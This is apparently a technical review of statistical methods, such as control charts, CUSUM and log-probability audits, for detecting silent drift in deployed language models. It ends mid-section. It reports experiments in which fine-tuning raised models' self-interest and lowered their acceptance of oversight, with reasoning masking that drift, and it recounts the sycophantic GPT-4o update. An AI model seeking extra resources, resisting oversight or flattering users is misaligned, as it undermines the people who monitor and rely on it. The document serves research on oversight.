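Researchers can tell which alarms are false when they change an AI system on purpose or make sure that it doesn't change. Helm and colleagues did this with simulated agents. Other researchers have given hospital AI the wrong kind of scan, continued conversations until the model could no longer follow them, and trained models on measured amounts of bad medical advice.

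### How much an unchanged model varies

The simplest experiment changes nothing and measures how much a model's answers vary on their own. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* sent the same prompts repeatedly to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and divided the number of different answers by the number of attempts. At a temperature of 0.7, the result was 0.99 for both models, so almost no answer appeared twice. At temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next token and repeat itself exactly, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.24 and Llama 0.09, or about seven and three different answers in 30 attempts. Swapping a few words of the prompt for synonyms raised these figures to 0.57 and 0.27.

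A control chart would usually be less noisy than these figures, because they count any difference in wording. For example, two refusals worded differently count as different answers, even though they have the same behaviour score.

The variation at temperature zero comes largely from rounding. Computers add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling, and rounded sums differ slightly with the order. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this barely affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but it matters for those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Chauvin and colleagues use prompts whose most likely tokens are nearly tied, with probabilities in that range, so their test might raise a false alarm if a provider moved an unchanged model to new hardware.

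Some of an unchanged model's answers will switch from right to wrong, or back. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, separate this noise from a real loss of accuracy by comparing two versions of a model question by question. They ignore every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the versions are equally accurate, about half of the remaining answers should switch from right to wrong. If 100 answers switched, 60 or more would go from right to wrong by chance only about 3% of the time.

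Pairing the questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and a tenth of its answers switch between right and wrong. Pairing then cuts the variance of the difference in accuracy to a fifth of what it would be if each version answered a separate set of questions. To detect a one-point drop 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a tester needs about 6,200 questions with pairing and about 31,000 per version without it. In their tests, Kübler and colleagues could attribute a measured drop of 0.3 points to real degradation.

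They also recommend dropping questions whose answers almost never change, since these cost money and provide little information. It would still be wise to keep some in a fixed probe set, because a large update could change those answers too.

### Control charts for unusual scans

An AI system that reads medical images may fail on images unlike those it learned from. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) built control charts to detect such images. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and the chart plots how similar that list is to the average over the training images. The limits are three standard deviations above and below the training mean. The table shows the results for single images.

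| Ordinary images | Unusual images | Unusual images flagged | Ordinary images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices in other directions | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Chest X-rays | Other scans, such as MRI and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adults' chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays from a US collection | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% |

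If the similarities followed a normal distribution, the last column would show 0.27% in every row. One likely reason the rates are higher is that a network represents the images it was trained on more uniformly than new ones, so limits based on the training images are too narrow. An operator can avoid this by setting the limits with images the network was not trained on. With the current limits, a hospital that receives 96 adult and four child X-rays in a day would flag three or four of the child X-rays and about 14 of the adult ones.

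Zamzmi and colleagues simulated drift over 60 days, with 100 images a day, and charted the daily average. Up to 1% of images were unusual in the first month, and between 2% and 5% in the second. When the unusual images were CT slices in the wrong direction, a CUSUM signalled two days after the change and a Shewhart chart signalled on day 34. When they were other kinds of scan, the CUSUM signalled on the first day of the change, while the Shewhart chart came close to its limit but did not signal. The CUSUM also detected the arrival of children's X-rays within a day, but it had raised alarms before the change. They suggest that older children's X-rays resemble adults', which would explain a failure to detect the children's X-rays better than it explains early alarms.

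One simulated stream of each kind gives little information about how often false alarms occur. The paper calls a threshold of four standard deviations common, and for normally distributed readings a two-sided CUSUM with that threshold has an ARL0 of 168. About one in seven months without a change would contain a false alarm. The CT images also had no patient identities, so the analysis had to treat slices from the same patient as independent, much as a naive refusal chart treats conversations from the same user.

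These charts track the AI system's inputs, so an alarm means that the patients or the scanners have changed. An operator looking for silent drift could use a chart of inputs to help rule out such changes. If refusals jump while the inputs look normal, the operator has reason to suspect the model.

At least one hospital has used control charts on AI output. Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, charted the outlines an AI system drew on scans for planning radiotherapy. In six months the charts flagged 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift. Nobody had introduced these changes deliberately, so the counts alone aren't enough to tell how many alarms were false.

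### Thresholds that suit only one setting

An alarm threshold that works for large batches of data can fail for small ones. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from the same census records, so every alarm was false. One measure tested was the population stability index, a popular measure that sorts the data into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. By convention, a value above 0.2 raises an alarm. The index exceeded this limit on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 350 or more. This happened because sampling noise alone gives an average value of about 0.18 with 50 records, and the conventional limit does not adjust for batch size.

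With default settings, the maximum mean discrepancy hardly ever signalled in Singh's tests. It gave almost no false alarms, but it also missed nearly every change when the experiment raised people's ages by up to 20 years.

*KAISEN* (2026) injected drift into models that predict patients' risks and tested three CUSUM thresholds over 48 runs. It does not recommend any of them. A threshold tuned on one population gives a different false-alarm rate in another whose readings vary by a different amount. In one group of patients, the highest threshold removed all false alarms, but the added delay in detecting drift would let a degraded model go on scoring patients.

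### Conversations that lose track

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) comes closest to testing control charts on chatbot conversations. Şenol tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 30 dialogues each. In each dialogue, the model must keep track of something for 100 turns, such as the stock in several warehouses. One message might report that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many it now holds. A program computes the right answer at every turn.

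The models did not change, but their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed equally easy. In a second version, each message came with a correct summary of the current stock instead of the conversation so far, and accuracy stayed between 65% and 71% over turns 21 to 100.

In 18 of each model's dialogues the difficulty of the questions changed at known turns, and in the other 12 it stayed constant. Şenol tested whether any of five detectors could have given warning: CUSUM, EWMA, Page–Hinkley (a close relative of CUSUM), DDM and ADWIN. DDM detects a rise in the error rate above its lowest level so far, and ADWIN detects a point at which recent data differ from older data. Each detector took the average of the last 20 turns as input. Its threshold was the most sensitive one that gave an alarm in at most 5% of the constant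 dialogues, and an alarm counted as a detection only if it came within 33 turns of the change.

This calibration failed when the models received the full conversation. Accuracy also collapsed in the constant dialogues, so for most settings no accuracy threshold met the 5% target. Charts of other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes. Accuracy began to fall at the first turn, which left no healthy baseline period.

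The version with correct summaries removed the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM of accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A rule based on the coherence of the model's reasoning signalled in 11 of the 18 changed dialogues on Llama and 16 of 18 on Gemma, but it also signalled in 6 of the 12 constant dialogues on Llama and 3 of 12 on Gemma.

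Some of this failure came from the design, because the detectors needed 40 turns before they could signal and some changes came at turn 34. A later version used single turns and took turns 1 to 30 as its baseline. With thresholds again set on GPT-4o-mini, it caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes on each model, but it also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 constant Llama dialogues. Charting accuracy requires the right answers, which a deployed system seldom has. Charting coherence in the same way doesn't require them, but it caught only 5 to 8 of the 18 changes. Where both charts signalled, the coherence chart typically did so 27 turns later than the accuracy chart on Llama and 10 turns later on Gemma.

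One of the five detectors, ADWIN, never raised an alarm because the program left out a term in its formula. Testing on quiet dialogues could not reveal this error, since a detector that never signals raises no false alarms. Repeating the affected analyses with a corrected version did not change any conclusions. Şenol now recommends first showing that a detector can signal at all on streams of the intended length.

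### What twelve quiet dialogues prove

With 12 constant dialogues, one alarm is a rate of 8%, so a threshold meets a 5% target only if it gives no alarms. Even no alarms in 12 dialogues is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a chart that gives a false alarm in 22% of dialogues still has a 5% chance of giving none in 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The 12 dialogues contain 1,200 readings, and having no alarms in them shows only that ARL0 is probably above 400 readings.

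This makes it less clear how much of the trouble on Llama came from a failure to transfer between models. Three or more alarms in 12 dialogues would occur about 2% of the time if the true false-alarm rate were 5%, and about half the time if it were 22%. The threshold may therefore have been too sensitive from the start, including on GPT-4o-mini. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 dialogues in a row without an alarm.

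### The smallest detectable drop

Even a well-calibrated chart can't learn much from one conversation. Şenol derives a limit for a chart that averages the last W turns of m conversations. Let accuracy be p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, and let s₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) and s₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) be the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer. To keep the chance of a false alarm at α, the threshold must lie z_α s₀/√(mW) below p₀, where z_α is the matching point of the normal distribution. To catch the change with probability β, p₁ must lie a further z_β s₁/√(mW) below the threshold. The drop must therefore be at least

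(z_α s₀ + z_β s₁) / √(mW).

For α = 5% and β = 80%, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. The table gives the smallest detectable drop when accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20. The middle column is calculated with the 5% divided among the 67 turns at which the chart could raise an alarm. The last column comes from simulations of the detectors.

| Conversations pooled | Looking once (points) | Looking at 67 turns (points) | Simulated detectors (points) |
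|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 38 | about 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 18 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points, so a chart of one conversation was unlikely to detect them. Pooling conversations improves detection in proportion to the square root of the number pooled. When Şenol pooled six at a time, a CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change on both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two pools of constant dialogues, and one of those four pools raised an alarm.

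The formula assumes every answer is independent. In Şenol's experiment the "users" were scripts of calibrated difficulty, but real users would differ from one another. If 18 new users contribute 20 turns each and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the smallest drop detectable in a single look rises from about 5 points to nearly 8.

### Why the other measures stayed reassuring

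Şenol also charted three measures that don't require knowing the correct answers. Coherence is high when successive steps of the model's reasoning don't contradict each other. Stability is how similar the wording is across several replies to the same message, and consistency is how often those replies agree on the final answer. On GPT-4o-mini with the full conversation, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.79 to 0.64, while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

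If the model misses the delivery of 40 crates and treats warehouse B as empty, it answers 20 instead of 60 when 20 more arrive. Its reasoning contains no contradiction, because 0 + 20 is 20. Repeated replies also agree, because they all start from the same transcript, which contains the mistake. As wrong answers pile up in the transcript, the model has more of them to copy, and its later replies grow more alike.

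A chart designed to detect only falling stability would miss this. A two-sided chart might signal the rise in stability, but an operator would be unlikely to infer from that alarm that nine in ten answers were wrong. An operator worried about accuracy therefore needs at least some prompts with known answers.

### Drift in known doses

Kaplan deliberately changed his models by known amounts, whereas Şenol's never changed. He fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason first. His main probes tested self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access or resources than its task needed. Another AI model labelled each reply as aligned or not.

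Kaplan compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct advice, because fine-tuning has effects of its own. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. He also paired the two models' answers to each probe.

The null test showed that when nothing has changed, the measurement detects no more differences than expected by chance. Forty versions of the models answered every self-interest probe twice, and the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 cases for willingness to accept oversight and in none for harmful requests.

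The judge contributed little of the noise. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same replies twice, and it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance in a comparison. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore reduce the standard error by at most 8%, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it by 29%.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a single test at the 5% significance level would catch 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and so varied little. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. For the 35 questions about harmful requests, each asked in a single wording, it was 11 to 23 points.

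A daily chart needs stricter limits than a 5% test. With limits at three standard errors, the shift must be 3.84 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being caught in one reading, or 4.4 points instead of 3.2. But Kaplan's standard errors include variation from the choice of the 30 questions. A chart that always uses the same questions doesn't have that variation from day to day, so it could detect somewhat smaller shifts than these figures suggest.

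The server can also add noise. Readings of the unmodified Qwen on two rented servers differed by 2.8 points, nearly as much as the smallest drift he could detect. Most of the gap disappeared when he excluded replies based on a misreading of the question. This is another reason for a baseline to cover several days and, if possible, several machines.

### Changes that an overall score misses

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of questions covering seven kinds of behaviour. The model trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, with a 95% interval from 8.2 points lower to 2.4 higher, so there was no clear change. But its results worsened by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight. The overall score weights all seven behaviours equally, so these two changes together lowered it by only about 5 points. Kaplan then wrote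 new questions for both behaviours, because picking out the largest changes after seeing the results exaggerates them. On the new questions, self-interest worsened by 12 points, and the worsening on oversight was too small to be sure of.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a similar result for conversation topics. After a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never signalled, even when it sent 30% of replies to its best judge. A monitor with a separate betting test for each topic detected the drop, with thresholds raised to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at the intended level.

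### Drift hidden by reasoning

The table shows how many percentage points each of Kaplan's fine-tuned models moved on self-interest compared with the same model trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
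| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At a dose of 75%, reasoning hid almost all of a 30-point drift. In a separate run at the same dose, even a little reasoning hid most of the drift, which was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with reasoning limited to 256 tokens. The limit usually cut the model off before it had finished.

Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer occurred in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model does not seem to have reasoned its way to bad answers and then hidden them. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also allow its original safety training to take effect again.

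An operator would therefore need to run the probes both with and without reasoning, where the provider allows it. Changes also become harder to date. If a provider altered a model's weights in January and lowered its default reasoning effort in March, a chart under default settings might not signal until March, and an investigator would probably blame only the new setting.

### When the judge changes

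Kaplan's judge stayed the same throughout. Li tested what happens when the judge changes, using a fixed set of items that people had already rated. The current judge re-rates one of these items at regular intervals, and a betting test tracks the gap between its ratings and the human ones. Because the items are fixed, only a change in the judge can change this gap. A second betting test tracks the live scores. If both tests signal, the rule attributes the change to the judge, unless the signal from the fixed items comes too long after the one from the live scores.

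When Li replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, which also lowered the live scores, it attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The method works only if the fixed items are scored often enough to reveal a change in the judge before the live scores trigger an alarm about the model.

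Li also tried a method described as common in industry, which repeats a 5% significance test on a moving window after every new rating. It gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. A Page–Hinkley detector calibrated to avoid such false alarms detected a subtle change of judge only 8% of the time. None of these methods, including Li's own, can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the users within a topic, because both change the live scores and do not affect the fixed items.

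### Scripted users and small models

None of these experiments includes a varied population of real users. Şenol's messages came from a program, and Kaplan's probes were the same for every model. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about noise in the model and the judge, but almost none about how often a chart of live traffic would raise a false alarm because users differ or the mix of users changes.

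The language models were also small or, by late 2026, old. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 date from 2024, and Kaplan's two models have eight and nine billion parameters. Kaplan's fine-tuning was deliberate and often heavy, and he did not test any provider's real updates. Şenol tried a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but left it out because it answered too many of even the hardest questions correctly.

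## Observations of deployed language models

An outsider who gets an alarm about a commercial model rarely learns whether it was correct, because the provider seldom discloses what it changed and when. Repeated measurements of real services can therefore show that behaviour has changed, but not how often alarms are false. Providers' own fault reports give the cause, the dates and the share of traffic affected, which is often enough to work out whether a control chart could have caught the fault.

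### Two readings of the same service

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reports large differences, including a clear decline in GPT-4's ability to follow simple instructions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these were openly different versions. The study therefore measured how much an update can change a model's behaviour, not whether a provider had secretly made one.

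A model's behaviour can also change without any loss of ability. For example, a model that starts putting formatting marks around its code will fail a test that runs its output exactly as written, even if the code is as good as before. The failure still matters to someone whose product depends on the old format. A chart would signal for either kind of change, so the operator has to read some answers before calling it a decline in ability.

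Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the model served under the name ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. They had another model, Kimi K2, play a troubled or conspiratorial user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and graded the replies for behaviours such as flattery and pushing back. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. Kaplan notes that OpenAI can update the model behind this name. A complete reversal is hard to attribute to noise, but 14 conversations is a small sample, and Kimi K2 was also a hosted model that could have changed between the tests.

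In the same study, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the interface for programs, as in ChatGPT, even though the study used an API model name that OpenAI offers for evaluating the chat product. An outsider who sends probes through the API may therefore miss changes that affect ChatGPT users.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tracked a narrower behaviour over 13 months. Models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the route used for testing. The fourth was still available under the same identifier, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later. This repeat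 serves as a rough null test because an update is less likely in five weeks than in a year.

### One token an hour

Two measurements a year apart can't show when a change happened, and frequent testing gets expensive. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues, who later developed the B3IT test described above, found a far cheaper signal in token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it selects one, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. Of the 710 services that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 returned them.

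The prompt is the single letter "x", and the service returns one token with its log probabilities. The auditor collects several replies from each of two periods and averages the log probability of each token. If token i averages aᵢ in the first period and bᵢ in the second, the test statistic over n tokens is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

For example, if two tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2 at first and −0.6 and −1.0 later, S is (0.1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.15. When a token is missing from a reply, the auditor gives it the lowest log probability in that reply. Log probabilities fluctuate a little even in an unchanged model, so the auditor shuffles replies between the two sets, as Stability Monitor does, to see how large S gets by chance.

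To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained some versions further on 1 to 512 examples, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The table compares their method with a short algebra quiz and with Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers. "Reliably" means an AUC of at least 0.9, and the costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices.

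| Test | Overall AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it detects reliably | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | 50% | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It had more trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, because LoRA changes the weights much less (about 3,000 times less after one step on the smallest model). The confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap, so the log-probability test may not be more accurate overall than the algebra quiz, but it costs less.

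Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints, each a single model at one of ten providers, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at the host Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had only 6.9 years of tracking in total, so finding no suspected changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

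Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. This is partly because companies hosting open-weight models accounted for about three-quarters of the tracking time. If open-weight and other models had changed at the same rate, about 27 of the changes would have been on open-weight models.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, Lambda declined to share details, and Nebius also declined but said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 were on free services and also appeared on the paid versions, so they are probably not separate events. In another, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to how the service splits text into tokens.

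### A limit of twelve standard deviations

The alarm rule for the 189 endpoints differs from the test in the benchmark. Every hour, it computes S between the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them. It signals when S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values.

A limit of twelve standard deviations is less extreme than it seems, because 189 endpoints produce 4,536 readings a day. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, a one-sided limit at three standard deviations would give about six false alarms a day, or some 500 over the whole study. A limit at twelve would give none, but the normal distribution is a poor approximation that far from the mean. For a distribution of any shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that no more than one reading in 145 lies that far above the mean, which would allow up to 31 false alarms a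 day. The true rate is somewhere between these figures, and measuring it would require a long period in which the providers confirmed that nothing had changed.

The estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain. Consecutive values of S share 23 of the 24 readings in each window, so 100 consecutive values cover only about three separate pairs of windows. If the readings vary little during that time, the estimate can be much too low, and a change of twelve estimated standard deviations may then be small.

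The floor of 1.0 guards against false alarms from random fluctuation, which seldom changes a typical token's probability by the factor of about 2.7 needed for S to reach 1.0. The floor also excludes small changes. One step of fine-tuning almost certainly moves S by far less than 1.0, so the sensitivity measured in the benchmark does not apply to the field study. Most of the 37 alarms probably reflect real, large changes, and the rule would have missed smaller ones.

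The running mean and standard deviation in this rule should exclude the latest readings. After a sudden change, S climbs steadily for 24 hours as new readings fill the later window. If the running window extended to the previous hour, it would include this climb, and from the fourth hour S would be less than twelve standard deviations above the mean, however large the change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying a CUSUM instead.

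The method also depends on providers' cooperation. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked one-token requests there, but not on OpenAI's own API.

### A daily panel for Claude Opus 5.5

A shift in log probabilities doesn't show whether answers have become worse. LiveNerf, an independent developer's project, tests accuracy directly. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes the project, which began about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The developer first asked the model 2,336 science, mathematics and general questions, four times each. For about 97% of the questions, the four answers were either all right or all wrong. LiveNerf kept 78 of the questions that the model got right only some of the time, and has asked them every day since, together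 with 12 control questions.

| Measure | First ten days (baseline) | Second ten days | Third ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.4% | 59.2% | 57.1% |
| Change from baseline, with standard error (points) | none | +0.7 ± 1.8 | −1.5 ± 1.8 |
| Median output (tokens) | 588 | 606 | 594 |

Neither change met the threshold the developer had set in advance. LiveNerf can reliably detect changes of about 6.6 points or more over ten days, so a smaller decline may have happened. But if a 6.6-point decline affected only the 78 panel questions, accuracy on the full set of 2,336 would fall by about 0.2 points.

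NinjaHawk also tested known changes. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to medium cut output by 26%. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points with a standard error of 3.9, which could easily be chance. Low effort cut output by 62% and accuracy by 8.3 ± 4.5 points. In the daily readings, median output varied by only about 3% between periods, so a chart of output length should reveal a cut in effort well before a chart of accuracy does.

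Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 ± 6.3 points, so accuracy did not distinguish the two models in that test. Output fell by about 23%. NinjaHawk correctly concludes that LiveNerf's accuracy scores can't rule out such a swap.

An audit of 80 questions, including two that LiveNerf later excluded, found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Choosing questions that a model answers inconsistently tends to select badly written ones. Such flaws do less harm when detecting drift than when ranking models, because a wrong key stays wrong every day. But if an update made the model better at a question with a wrong key, its score would drop. The developer published the problems but kept the panel unchanged, because replacing questions partway through would have altered the measurement.

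LiveNerf runs its questions through a fixed version of Claude Code with fixed settings. This removes a source of noise, but the panel may not detect changes to ordinary users' default settings. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a broader public tracker that runs coding tests on models from six companies every four hours. It keeps a separate Page–Hinkley detector for each of three sets of tests. At six readings a day, a detector with an ARL0 of 370 readings would give a false alarm about every two months for each model.

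### Length on live traffic

LiveNerf's output length is steady because its questions never change. On live traffic, length can drift even when a model is supposed to be frozen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) checked 40 such models that people had compared with rival models, using at least three months of data and 2,000 answers for each. Only eight had a stable answer length after adjustment for the rival model, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 shrank by 4.0% a month for 6.6 months, about 23% in total, and those from a dated version of Claude 3 Opus shrank by 3.2% a month.

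The paper treats such trends as a sign that providers changed how they served the models. That may be right, but the trends are as large or larger for some models with public weights. ChatGLM-6B's answers, for example, shrank by 22.7% a month. Its host may have altered the settings, or users may have started asking for different things in ways that prompt length and language don't capture. A length chart with a baseline from the first month would probably have signalled for many of these models, but it would not have shown the operator which explanation was right.

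### Audits for substituted models

Some companies resell access to other firms' models, and a dishonest reseller could save money by substituting a cheaper model. Auditors who look for substitution have an advantage over those who look for drift, because they can test the official service against itself, where any alarm is false.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reseller has substituted another model for the official one. It uses questions about obscure facts that the official model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong, because other models rarely make the same mistakes. The auditor first measures how often the official model disagrees with its own earlier answers and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate. The test raises an alarm if the reseller's answers disagree significantly more often. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have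 made economic sense. It raised no false alarms when 16 official services were each tested against themselves, or in 30 more trials under varied settings.

The test raised no false alarms in 46 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 6%. Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on real reselling platforms, and seven failed. A 6% rate would produce fewer than two false alarms on average among 28 endpoints, so most of the seven probably differed from the official service.

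A service can fail a test for model changes even when it still runs the same model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to pick from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, 250 times in all, and compare how often it picks each option. Their test has a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but for some models a minor change of settings was enough to cause a failure. Such a failure is a false alarm for a customer checking whether a reseller uses the advertised model, but a correct alarm for an operator watching for silent drift.

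*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only one reply to each prompt from the service. The test scores each reply by how probable its words are under a trusted copy of the model, then ranks that score among the scores of the copy's own replies. If the service is genuine, every rank is equally likely. On real services, small mismatches in settings affected this test less than they affected tests that compare strings of text. Like the other tests that rely on a trusted copy, it works only for models with public weights.

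### What Anthropic missed in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is the fullest public account of a missed change. On August 5, 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes excluded the most probable next token from the model's options.

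The first fault affected users very unequally. Routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers from Claude by late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic did not open an incident until early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. Its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), credits users' reports with helping to isolate the faults. Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading most conversations. Complaints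 jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect this with the routine change made the same day.

The first phase would have been hard to detect on a chart of the overall average. If a wrong server raised the share of visibly faulty answers from 5% to 25%, with 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise by 0.16 percentage points. At 1,000 conversations a day, that is a quarter of a standard deviation of the daily rate. At a million a day, sampling noise almost disappears, but changes in the mix of users may still move the daily rate by 0.2 points, as in the earlier example. A Shewhart chart would then take about 70 days on average to signal and a CUSUM about 15, compared with the 24 days that the first phase lasted. If 16% of requests were affected, as in the worst hour, the rise would be 3.2 points, and either chart would signal almost at once.

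Fixed prompts suffer from the same dilution. At 0.8%, a panel of 78 questions would get a misrouted answer less than once a day.

A separate average for each group of servers would have avoided much of the dilution. A news story or a new kind of user affects all servers in the same hour, so comparing servers cancels most of those effects, as long as the routing doesn't sort users by what they ask. The stray characters needed a different chart because they would hardly change an average quality score. Thai script in answers to English questions is normally so rare that a simple count should show the fault quickly. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

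### An update that users liked

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update reached ChatGPT's users in general, so dilution was not the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that standard evaluations looked good before release and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Two days of early use and user feedback made the sycophancy clear, and the company began a full rollback on April 28.

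If anyone had been scoring the model's answers for sycophancy, a chart of the average score would probably have signalled on the first day. A chart of users' approval might have shown an improvement, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly. A measure used in training is therefore a poor choice for detecting harm caused by that training.

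### Three changes in Claude Code

Anthropic published a second account in April 2026, after two months of complaints about Claude Code. By then some users had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). Besides the lower reasoning effort and the instruction to write shorter answers, described earlier, a bug affected sessions from March 26 to April 10. If a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn instead of only once, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

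Each change would have moved a different measure:

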